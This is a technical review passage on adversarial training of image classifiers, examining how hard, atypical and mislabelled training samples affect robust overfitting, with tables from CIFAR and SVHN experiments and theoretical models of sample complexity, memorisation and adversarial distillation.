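Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, blame small-loss samples instead. When they removed large-loss samples from epoch 100 onwards, the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still fell. When they left out small-loss samples from the start, robustness no longer fell. They argue that as the network becomes more robust during training, attacks on some pictures become too weak to teach it anything useful, and fitting these pictures further does harm.

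But the set of small-loss samples in this experiment can change during training, because each step leaves out whichever samples have a loss in the chosen range at that moment. Yu and colleagues separated the samples whose loss was already small before the learning-rate drop from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. The network fitted those pictures only after epoch 100, which is also how Lee and colleagues' hard examples behave. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring the loss at different times.

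Some robust overfitting remains after the samples with a large loss at epoch 100 are removed. If the hardest pictures were the whole cause, removing them should have ended it. Samples of intermediate difficulty, which the network has half learned by then, may cause much of the overfitting. Ignoring every sample once its loss is small would probably reduce robust overfitting under all of these explanations, because it prevents the network from fitting any picture very closely.

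Fitting hard samples late in training is the cause with the strongest experimental support, because adding such samples makes the fall worse. Copied labels may explain why fitting them does harm, so the two accounts are compatible. These experiments do not show how much of the damage comes from atypical samples in particular, because they selected images by error, loss or predicted probability, which do not distinguish atypical samples from mislabelled ones.

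## What happens when atypical samples are removed

Adversarially trained networks classify typical test samples better, with and without an attack, when the training set contains no atypical samples. The benefit is much smaller over a whole test set. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that stopped training near peak performance, removing difficult images raised robust accuracy by at most about 1.6 percentage points and usually lowered clean accuracy.

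### Varying the share of atypical samples

Xu and colleagues built three versions of CIFAR-100. Each contained all the typical training samples (memorisation scores below 0.02) plus none, a random fifth or all of the atypical ones (scores above 0.15). They left out samples with scores in between. They then ran 200 epochs of PGD adversarial training on each version, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

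Xu and colleagues tested only on typical pictures. They excluded any test picture on which an atypical training picture had an influence above 0.02, and any that networks with standard training classify correctly less than 80% of the time. On the remaining pictures, a ResNet-18 trained without atypical samples had a clean accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52% under 20-step PGD. Including all the atypical samples in training lowered these to 85% and 44%. The harm grew with the share of atypical samples, and it also appeared with a wider network and on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

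Standard training showed no such harm. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on typical test samples was even slightly higher with all the atypical samples included.

The three versions differ in size as well as composition, and Xu and colleagues did not compare them with random subsets of equal size. The harm is probably larger than it looks, because the full version has about 20,000 more pictures than the typical-only version, and extra data normally improves robustness.

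A bigger limitation is that the experiment measures accuracy only on typical test samples. A network trained without atypical samples should do much worse on atypical test samples, so its overall accuracy could be higher or lower.

The figures also come from the last epochs, when robust overfitting has had its full effect. At the most robust checkpoint of the 160-epoch run on the complete dataset, robust accuracy on typical samples was 59.0%. This is seven points higher than after removing every atypical sample and training to the end. The comparison is rough, because the schedules differed and the complete dataset includes samples with intermediate scores. Accuracy on typical samples also fell slightly in the run without atypical samples, so atypical samples cannot be the only cause of the late decline.

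### A plate that looks like an apple

Xu and colleagues blame atypical samples that resemble another class. One CIFAR-100 picture of a plate, for instance, looks very much like an apple. Its label is right, but a network that memorises it learns to associate apple-like features with "plate" and becomes worse at telling ordinary apples from plates. In other examples, atypical pictures that a network assigned to a wrong class with a probability above 80% also looked like that class.

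Standard training may avoid the problem because a network can memorise the plate from incidental details that no apple has. Adversarial training makes networks rely more on features people would recognise, which the plate shares with apples.

To test the idea, Xu and colleagues compared the activations $h(x)$ of the last hidden layer for pairs of typical training samples from different classes. They call their measure "cosine distance" and define it as

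$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{h(x_1)\cdot h(x_2)}{\|h(x_1)\|_2\,\|h(x_2)\|_2}\right]$$

| Network | No atypical samples | A fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| WRN28 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

They interpret the falling values as classes moving closer together. But the formula is for cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. Taken literally, the table would therefore mean that atypical samples push the classes further apart.

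The formula is probably a misprint, and the values are probably cosine distances, or one minus the similarity. They rise throughout standard training, as distances between classes should, because networks normally separate classes better as they learn. On this reading, the average similarity between classes in the ResNet-18 rises from 0.34 to 0.41 when all the atypical samples are present.

A smaller distance between classes is not enough to explain the harm from atypical samples. In standard training, networks trained with more atypical samples also had smaller distances between classes at the same epoch, but their accuracy on typical samples did not suffer.

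*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* tests the mechanism more directly, although with hard examples rather than atypical ones. It ranks CIFAR-10 pictures by "quality", the share of epochs in which a network classifies them correctly under attack. Dong, Liu and Shang then took a network at its peak robust accuracy and trained it for 30 more epochs with an attack that pushed pictures of every other class towards "airplane". Robust accuracy on airplanes was much lower than when the attack targeted another class. The difference was insignificant when they used only high-quality pictures.

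A low-quality picture is often ambiguous, so an attack can give it real airplane features. Because the label stays the same, the network then learns that these features do not mean "airplane", much as it learns from the plate that apple-like features can mean "plate".

### Removing the hardest samples from CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues ranked images by training error and compared the effect of removing the 10,000 hardest with that of removing the 10,000 easiest. They used a WRN-28-10 network and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

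| CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Removing the easiest pictures had almost no effect on clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 2.09 points. The two reduced sets are the same size, so size cannot explain the 3.65-point difference in robust accuracy between the models trained on them.

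Lee and colleagues varied the share of hard pictures they removed between 0 and 35%, and robust accuracy rose up to about 20% and then declined. Beyond that point they were probably removing pictures of intermediate difficulty, from which the network can still learn something that remains useful under attack.

In these runs, Lee and colleagues trained the network on the complete dataset for 90 epochs, then removed the hard pictures, ten epochs before the learning-rate drop. The results therefore show what happens when a network stops training on hard pictures before it fits them, rather than when it never trains on them.

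The benefit also depends on the budget and the dataset. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, after Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of the training set in the same way. STL-10 is a small dataset of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, adaptive auto attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.75 | −0.26 | +0.76 |
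| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | −0.54 | +0.43 | +0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.47 | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −0.60 | −0.18 | +0.69 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | −0.28 | +2.64 | +5.67 |
| STL-10, 8/255 | −0.20 | −1.22 | +0.03 |

Removing hard images lowered robust accuracy at the smallest budget. With TRADES instead of PGD training, the gain on CIFAR-10 had already become a small loss at 4/255. The large gain on SVHN is difficult to interpret because the two attacks gave results almost 18 points apart even for the network trained on the full dataset.

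### Training on hard samples alone

Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on the ordinary test set.

| Training budget | Easy only, clean | Easy only, robust | Hard only, clean | Hard only, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
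| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In standard training, the hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* even found that standard training on the lower-quality half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than training on the higher-quality half. So the hard images contain plenty of information about the classes.

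At a budget of 8/255, the network trained on hard pictures had a robust accuracy of 8.68%. A network that output "truck" for every picture would score 10%, because no attack could change its output. But at 2/255, the network trained on hard pictures scored 22.54%, so adversarial training on these pictures can produce some robustness when the attack is weak enough.

The hardest 10,000 pictures are unevenly spread over the ten classes, which could have caused training on them to fail. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ruled this out by training on the 1,000 hardest pictures of each class. After PGD adversarial training, robust test accuracy was still no higher than about chance. Lower learning rates, a different optimiser and training for 600 epochs did not help, and the result was the same on SVHN. The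 choice of optimiser affected how well the network fitted the hard training pictures, but a better fit did not make it robust on new ones.

Training on hard pictures alone may fail even if they do no harm in a normal training set, where the network can learn the classes from easier ones. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of the data, starting with the easiest pictures and adding harder ones. Larger subsets improved robustness, but only with early stopping, so hard pictures can help before the network fits them closely.

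### Random labels on the hardest samples

Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures. In a separate run, they left the same pictures out of training from the start. They measured robustness at the end of training with adaptive auto attack.

| The 5,000 hardest pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with their own labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
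| Kept with random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Random labels lowered robust accuracy by 0.40 points, while removing the pictures raised it by 2.74. TRADES gave a similar pattern, with robust accuracies of 46.69% with the original labels, 46.15% with random labels and 48.78% with the pictures removed. Training on these pictures to the end therefore lowers robustness by about the same amount whether their labels are right or random.

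The 2.74-point gain is larger than the gains in the earlier runs partly because these networks trained to the end and lost much of their robustness. In the 110-epoch run, which ended soon after the learning-rate drop, the network trained on all the pictures reached 51.80% robust accuracy, about three points higher than the 48.81% from removing the 5,000 hardest pictures and training to the end. As with the atypical samples in CIFAR-100, ending training early seems to improve robustness more than removing pictures does.

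### Comparison with random removal

Unlike Feldman and Zhang, neither Xu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared their main results with those from removing the same number of images at random.

One of Lee and colleagues' supplementary experiments comes close to testing the removal of atypical samples. They trained a network on the 10,000 hardest pictures plus 10,000 random ones until the learning-rate drop, then continued in separate runs with all of them, only the random ones or only the hard ones. Robust test accuracy rose only in the run that continued with only the random pictures. The random and hard halves are the same size, so the difference between the runs on each half comes from the kind of picture. But half of the starting set was hard by design, which exaggerates the influence hard pictures have in ordinary CIFAR-10.

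*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* includes the proper control, which is random removal. Dong, Liu and Shang removed growing shares of the training set, either at random or starting with the lowest-quality samples, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch each time with early stopping. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Random removal lowered it rapidly, but with PGD training it fell by less than one point after they removed the lowest-quality 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 this is 30,000 images, more than the roughly 20,000 that count as atypical.

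Low-quality images therefore improve robustness much less than average ones do. It is less clear whether they harm it, as the results of removing the lowest-quality 20% of CIFAR-10 show.

| Training method (budget 8/255) | Clean, all pictures | Clean, 20% removed | Robust, all pictures | Robust, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| TRADES | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |

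The 0.12-point gain with PGD training is too small to count as an improvement. TRADES gained 1.17 points but lost 3.57 points of clean accuracy. The benefit also depended on network capacity. When Dong, Liu and Shang trained increasingly deep networks with a larger budget of 12/255, the benefit of removing the lowest-quality 20% shrank, and it became a loss for the large WRN-34-10. Larger networks can presumably learn more of these pictures in a way that generalises to new ones.

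Lee and colleagues gained 1.56 points by removing the same share of pictures, and their network was nearly as large as the WRN-34-10, so capacity does not explain their bigger gain. The timing of the removal might, because their network trained on the hard pictures for 90 epochs first, while Dong, Liu and Shang's networks never trained on the removed ones. This would agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that hard pictures help if training stops early.

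Results also conflict on whether removal prevents the late decline in robustness. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 by removing about 30% of the images with PGD training and about 50% with TRADES. Yu and colleagues found that the decline persists without large-loss samples, including on other datasets and architectures and when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited. But they selected samples by their current loss, whereas Dong, Liu and Shang removed a fixed list based on ten earlier runs, so the two experiments removed different images.

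### Uneven removal across classes

Removing the hardest pictures also changes the balance between classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class, but the hard ones are concentrated in the bird, cat, deer, dog and frog classes. Lee and colleagues therefore compared removing the hardest 10% overall with removing the hardest 500 pictures of each class, using four measures of difficulty and TRADES training. With no pictures removed, robust accuracy was 54.08%.

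| Measure of difficulty | Hardest 10% overall | Hardest 10% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 54.64% | 54.22% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 54.45% | 54.01% |
| Length of the error vector | 54.28% | 54.07% |
| Consistency score | 54.25% | 53.97% |

Balanced removal lost nearly all the gain with every measure. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing makes removal less effective because the truly hard pictures are not evenly distributed, and they argue that forcing a balance selects the wrong pictures.

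The same figures can be interpreted less favourably. A network trained on fewer cat images will predict "cat" less often, so an attacker will find it harder to make the network mistake a truck or a ship for a cat. Overall robust accuracy could then rise while accuracy on cats falls. Lee and colleagues' PGD-trained network was already much more robust on the five easier classes (67.62%) than on the five harder ones (35.98%), which makes such a trade-off possible. Accuracy by class after removal would show which interpretation is right, but Lee and colleagues report it only for their own training method.

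Class balance may also affect Xu and colleagues' experiment. They used one memorisation threshold for all 100 classes, so some classes probably lost many more pictures than others. The gains in the table are also at most 0.56 points, so chance differences between runs could account for some of them.

### Disagreement between attacks

Removing hard pictures often appears to hurt robustness when robustness is measured with PGD. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, robustness at a budget of 8/255 fell under PGD but rose under the stronger attack. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* reports a similar result from five runs on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the network trained on all the pictures was about two points more robust than one trained without the lowest-quality 20%, even when the attack took 1,000 steps. It had no such advantage under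 AutoAttack.

Training on hard pictures therefore makes a network look more robust when tested with PGD than it is. Dong, Liu and Shang traced part of this effect to ambiguous pictures from similar classes. They started with 10,000 high-quality pictures and added 500 low-quality ones from one or two classes. Adding airplanes or ships alone slightly widened the gap between the robustness measured with PGD and with AutoAttack, but adding both widened it substantially. Adding horses with either airplanes or ships did not, and neither did adding high-quality airplanes and ships. They suspect that ambiguous airplanes and ships have similar features, so PGD attacks on them start from similar pictures and move in conflicting directions. This would weaken the attacks used in training and leave the network with flaws that PGD cannot find.

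Xu and colleagues used PGD to measure the fall from 52% to 44% on typical samples. If atypical samples have the same effect as hard ones, the true fall is larger. However, the difference between their two checkpoints was smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the measured harm is not always greater under a stronger attack. The seven-point fall in clean accuracy is the more reliable of their two results because it does not depend on the attack.

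### Atypical samples and hard examples in these experiments

Only Xu and colleagues selected samples by memorisation score, and they computed the scores on networks with standard training. An attack changes which pictures are difficult. Liu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by average loss, once for standard training and once for PGD training. A picture's position differed between the two rankings by an average of 17% of the list's length, compared with about 33% for two unrelated rankings. Some pictures that a network can classify from the rest of the data in standard training may therefore need memorising in adversarial training, and Xu and colleagues' typical set would include them.

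Lee and colleagues suggest recomputing the memorisation score with adversarial training, but consider that training networks with and without each picture would take too much computation. Feldman and Zhang's subsampling method would avoid most of those runs but still require thousands of adversarially trained networks.

The sets of hard pictures differ from the atypical set in both size and kind. Xu and colleagues count a little over 10% of CIFAR-10 as atypical. Lee and colleagues removed 20% of the dataset, so a large part of what they removed, perhaps nearly half, cannot be atypical by Xu and colleagues' threshold. Liu and colleagues found that many of the hardest CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Removing mislabelled pictures should raise clean accuracy, but it fell by 2.49 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so they must also have removed many useful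 pictures with correct labels.

Tiny ImageNet is the largest dataset used in these removal experiments, none of which combines memorisation scores with random removal and a strong attack. A test on CIFAR-100 would need only the published memorisation scores, randomly reduced training sets with the same number of images per class, and AutoAttack run on both the most robust and the final checkpoint.

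## Why rare samples resist robust learning

Adversarial training may fail on a rare sample because the training set contains too few similar samples, because the features the sample shares with its class are too weak to withstand an attack, or because the network cannot represent those features. More data should help if similar samples are scarce, and a larger network should help if capacity is the limit, but neither would help much if the sample's only useful features are weak.

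Generated training images and larger networks have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 75%, and clean accuracy has risen too, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. But these figures are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show how much of the gain came from rare samples.

### How many examples robust accuracy needs

The argument from scarcity goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which studies a problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input is $y\theta$ plus random noise, where $\theta$ is a fixed vector of $d$ values that average about 1 in size. The noise in each value has standard deviation $\sigma$, which may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so any single value is weak evidence of the class.

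A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector $\hat w$, and classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$. One training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1%, a sufficient number of examples is

$$n\ge\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\epsilon\le\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\\[2pt] c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d & \text{if }\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\le\epsilon\le\tfrac14\end{cases}$$

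where $c$ is a constant. No other learner can do much better. If $n\le c'\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, for another constant $c'$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than guessing.

The gap arises because the noise in the score $\hat w\cdot x$, which is a sum of $d$ products, mostly averages out, while the effects of an attack add up. An attacker can shift every input value by up to $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by as much as $\epsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, most of that sum is noise copied from the example. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so the attack no longer outweighs the signal once $n$ exceeds roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

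Suppose $d$ is 3,072, as for a CIFAR image, every value of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\sigma$ is 4, and the attacker may change each input value by up to 0.5. This budget exceeds the theorem's range, but the averaging classifier's accuracy follows directly from its score.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 74% |
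| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A subpopulation with a single training example corresponds to the first row. A network that memorises the example can classify similar unaltered pictures correctly, as Feldman's theory requires, while nearly all of them remain open to attack. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on atypical CIFAR-100 test samples.

One example is enough for robustness only if the budget is at most $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$, or about 0.034 when $d$ is 3,072. This is not comparable to the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255, although the numbers are close, because the budget in the model is relative to the size of the class signal. The constants $c$ and $c'$ are also unspecified, so the theorem does not determine how many pictures a real subpopulation needs.

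The model contains only two clusters, so it probably exaggerates the problem for some atypical samples. A lobster against a cluttered background still has claws, for example, and the network can learn about claws from other lobsters. The type of data also matters. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model in which every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a network that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs no extra data. Adding this rounding step to networks for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, greatly reduced the data they needed, but the step would not work for colour photographs.

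On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set under attack, but its test accuracy was only 47% under attack and about 87% on clean images. When they trained on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Both results are consistent with the argument from scarcity, but the accuracies are not broken down by how rare the samples are.

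### Samples that are rare only to a robust learner

The gap can be far larger than $\sqrt d$. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which a perfect robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn a robust one from a realistic amount of data.

Every input has $d-1$ large values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and one tiny value whose sign always matches the label. The large values also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with a separate entry for each of their $2^{d-1}$ combinations. A standard learner can use the tiny value alone. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust learner has to use the table, and it can learn an entry only from an example with that combination.

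For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses $d=23$, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner must guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

Each combination acts like one of Feldman's subpopulations, and nearly all appear in the training set at most once. A standard network doesn't need to memorise any of them, because the tiny value predicts every label. Memorisation scores computed with standard training would therefore all be near zero, yet a robust learner would have to memorise every example. A sample that is typical in standard training can thus be atypical in adversarial training.

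CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the data vary along them. They trained networks on selected components.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Result |
|---|---|
| All but the first 512, with about 2% of the variance | About 85% clean test accuracy |
| The last 1,024, with 0.02% of the variance | About 39% clean test accuracy |
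| The first 16, with about 72% of the variance | At least 99% clean training accuracy, about 43% clean test accuracy |
| The first 16 plus all but the first 512 | 86% clean test accuracy, 35% robust test accuracy |

A standard network can classify most pictures using variations so small that an attacker can overwrite them. A network can also fit the training labels using the strongest variations, which survive an attack, but what it learns generalises poorly to new pictures.

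Researchers measured the effect of more training data using networks built so that the output never changes by more than the input does. For such a network, one can prove that no change to the input within a set limit will alter a given answer. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct answers with such a proof. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 36/255, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised this accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra computation on the same data helped much less. On CIFAR-100, accuracy barely rose with more data when the training sets were smallest, so a little extra data may add hardly any robustness when examples are very scarce.

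### Robust, non-robust and memorisation features

Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the content of hard samples rather than their number. They start from the premise that an attack increases the difficulty of a hard sample more than that of an easy one. In a linear classifier with logistic loss, a sample's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the classifier gives the correct label. This value is 0.38 for a hard sample at a distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary and 0.05 for an easy one at a distance of 3. An attack that moves both towards the boundary by 1 raises the values to 0.62 and 0.12, so the difference between them grows from 0.33 to 0.50.

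The theorem assumes inputs of similar length and a budget below the average of the two distances. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the network's error grew markedly with the budget on hard pictures but hardly changed on easy ones.

Their main model has two classes and three kinds of feature. Robust features have an average size $\eta$ that exceeds the attacker's budget. Non-robust features have a smaller average, $\beta\eta$, whose sign an attacker can reverse. The memorisation feature is zero in normal samples. It is as strong as a robust feature in hard training samples, but only as strong as a non-robust feature in new hard samples. Every non-zero feature also has random noise of variance 1. With $\eta=2$ and $\beta=0.25$, the averages for the class $y=+1$ are as follows.

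| Feature | Normal sample | Hard sample in training | Hard sample in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each non-robust feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memorisation | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the budget $\epsilon$ is 1. The attacker can turn an average of 0.5 into −0.5, so adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. It divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio $m:n$, where $m$ is the number of normal training samples and $n$ the number of hard ones. The classifier also has a bias $b$, a constant it adds to every score. Its clean accuracy on new normal and new hard samples is then

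$$P_{\text{normal}}=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\eta+g)+\Phi(\eta-g)\big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

$$P_{\text{hard}}=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\beta\eta+h)+\Phi(\beta\eta-h)\big],\qquad h=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{n}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For robust accuracy, replace $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$ and $\beta\eta$ with $\beta\eta-\epsilon$.

Adding hard samples lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal samples (Theorem 6 in the paper). It raises clean accuracy on hard samples but lowers their robust accuracy (Theorem 7). With 900 normal samples and a bias of 0.5, the formulas give these values.

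| Test samples | Measure | 100 hard training samples | 450 hard training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean accuracy | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Normal | Robust accuracy | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Hard | Clean accuracy | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Hard | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 39.2% |

On a test set with nine normal samples for every hard one, clean accuracy rises from 91.7% to 92.5%, but robust accuracy falls from 78.1% to 76.4%. The trade-off in the model has the same direction as the one Lee and colleagues found by removing hard pictures from CIFAR-10.

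With only 100 hard samples, the memorisation feature has so little weight that the bias determines almost every prediction. The classifier puts all new hard samples in one class and is right half the time, with or without an attack, so the 50% robust accuracy in the first column does not reflect useful robustness. As the feature's weight grows, predictions start to depend on it, and the attacker can reverse it.

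This result requires a nonzero bias, which the proofs assume. With $b=0$, both $g$ and $h$ are zero and the formulas no longer depend on the number of hard samples. Clean accuracy on hard samples is then 69.1% and robust accuracy 30.9% for any training set with at least one hard sample. The model's two classes are mirror images, so the data don't require a bias. The derivation also assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1, but samples with an average feature of 2 nearly always exceed this.

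A bigger limitation is that the model assumes the effect it is meant to explain. Robust accuracy on hard samples falls because the memorisation feature is, by definition, weak in new samples. If the feature's average in new samples were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the same increase in hard training samples would raise robust accuracy from 50.0% to 60.8%. The theorems do not settle whether a memorised label carries over robustly to similar pictures, which is an empirical question.

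Lee and colleagues check the assumption against their CIFAR-10 experiments. A network trained without the hardest pictures fails on them under attack, and a network trained only on hard pictures has clean accuracy above chance but robust accuracy below it. Scarcity could explain the first result equally well, but their random-label experiment supports the model more specifically. A random label gives the memorisation feature a wrong weight rather than no weight, so the weakness should remain. Robust accuracy hardly changed, as expected.

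The model matches the experimental results less closely on typical samples. Xu and colleagues saw robust accuracy on these samples fall by eight points when they included atypical samples, but in the worked example, robust accuracy on normal samples falls by less than a point. In the formulas, the attacker cannot add the memorisation feature to a normal sample. If the attacker could do so at test time, and the weights stayed the same, robust accuracy on normal samples would fall from 78.4% to 66.6%. Training against that stronger attacker would produce different weights, so these figures only suggest where the rest of the drop might come from.

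### Unlearnable samples and robust teachers

In Lee and Chung's theorem, a network memorises the noise in a few samples whose signal it cannot represent. The theorem centres on an attacker who adds a memorised pattern to an ordinary picture. In simulations under the same conditions, robust training accuracy reached 100% while robust test accuracy collapsed.

They use this result to explain a puzzle in adversarial distillation. In this method, a network called the student sees attacked versions of pictures and learns to reproduce the class probabilities that an already robust network, the teacher, assigns to each picture. A more robust teacher often produces a less robust student, although one would expect the opposite.

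According to the theory, a teacher's effect depends on its confidence about samples the student cannot learn. Let $z$ be the student's score for the correct class and $q$ the probability the teacher gives that class. The derivative of the student's loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\sigma(z)-q$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability and $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The student starts with $z$ near 0 on an unlearnable sample. An ordinary label corresponds to $q=1$ and gives a derivative of −0.5, a steady push to raise the score, which the student can do only by memorising noise. A confident teacher has nearly the same effect. A teacher that is undecided, with $q=0.5$, gives a derivative of zero and leaves the student alone.

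The theorem makes this precise for two robust teachers. Both are confident about the learnable samples, so the student learns the shared signal from either. With the teacher that also recognises the second signal, the student memorises noise, and its robust test error ends near one half. With the teacher that does not recognise it, the student's robust test error tends to zero, even when training lasts long enough for noise to dominate in the other case.

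The attack used in training can alter only the patch that carries the signal, while the test attack can alter the whole input. Lee and Chung regard this as an easy case, in which failure is more significant. But the student therefore never trains against the attack that later defeats it. Training on attacks that include noise patterns might suppress some of the memorisation.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the prediction about teachers. As Lee and Chung raised the share of unlearnable pictures in the training set, the student of a confident teacher lost robustness, and the student of an uncertain teacher did not. The uncertain teacher's student levelled off below 100% robust training accuracy, so it left some pictures unfitted. Lee and Chung also compared one confident and one uncertain teacher across five distillation methods, with these average results.

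| Teacher | Final clean accuracy | Final robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Fall in robust accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on unlearnable samples | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| Uncertain on unlearnable samples | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The student that did not have to fit the unlearnable samples also had slightly higher clean accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the teachers probably differ on other samples too, and an uncertain teacher may help by softening every label. Across a larger collection of public models, however, students tended to be more robust when their teachers were more uncertain about unlearnable samples, and less robust when the teachers themselves were more robust.

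This theory predicts that a larger network would help, but more examples of the unrepresentable signal would not. Lee and Chung's larger networks did fail on fewer pictures. Prach and Lampert argue that capacity is not the current bottleneck, because their networks could fit nearly all of CIFAR-10 robustly. The two findings are compatible because a network can have enough capacity to fit each training label through incidental details and still be unable to represent a feature that would hold for new pictures.

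### Separation between classes

Accuracy and robustness unavoidably trade off when classes overlap, or are so close that an attacker can move an input from one to the other. In a well-known 2018 example from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, one strong feature matches the label most of the time, and many weak features together match it almost always. A classifier needs the weak features for the highest accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all.

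In standard image datasets, pictures with different labels are generally too far apart for an attacker to make them identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched each dataset for the closest two pictures with different labels. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can change each picture's colour values by up to a fixed budget, and so can make two pictures identical only if the distance between them is at most twice that budget.

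| Dataset | Smallest distance between test and training pictures | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for Restricted ImageNet and SVHN exclude a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. For SVHN, this removes three of the 73,257 pictures.

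Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, compute the distance from the input $x$ to the nearest possible member of that class, $\mathcal X^{(i)}$, divided by $r$:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest value. For an unaltered input, this value is 0 for the correct class and at least 2 for the others. An attack of size $r$ changes each value by at most 1, so at worst it produces a tie. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attack size.

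The measurements include atypical and mislabelled pictures, so even the most unusual CIFAR-10 training picture is far enough from the other classes for a classifier to fit it robustly. A crab labelled as a lobster is also far enough from every correctly labelled crab, provided that no two of the pictures are near-copies. Separation in pixel space is therefore a weak condition, which a dataset can meet even when some of its labels are wrong.

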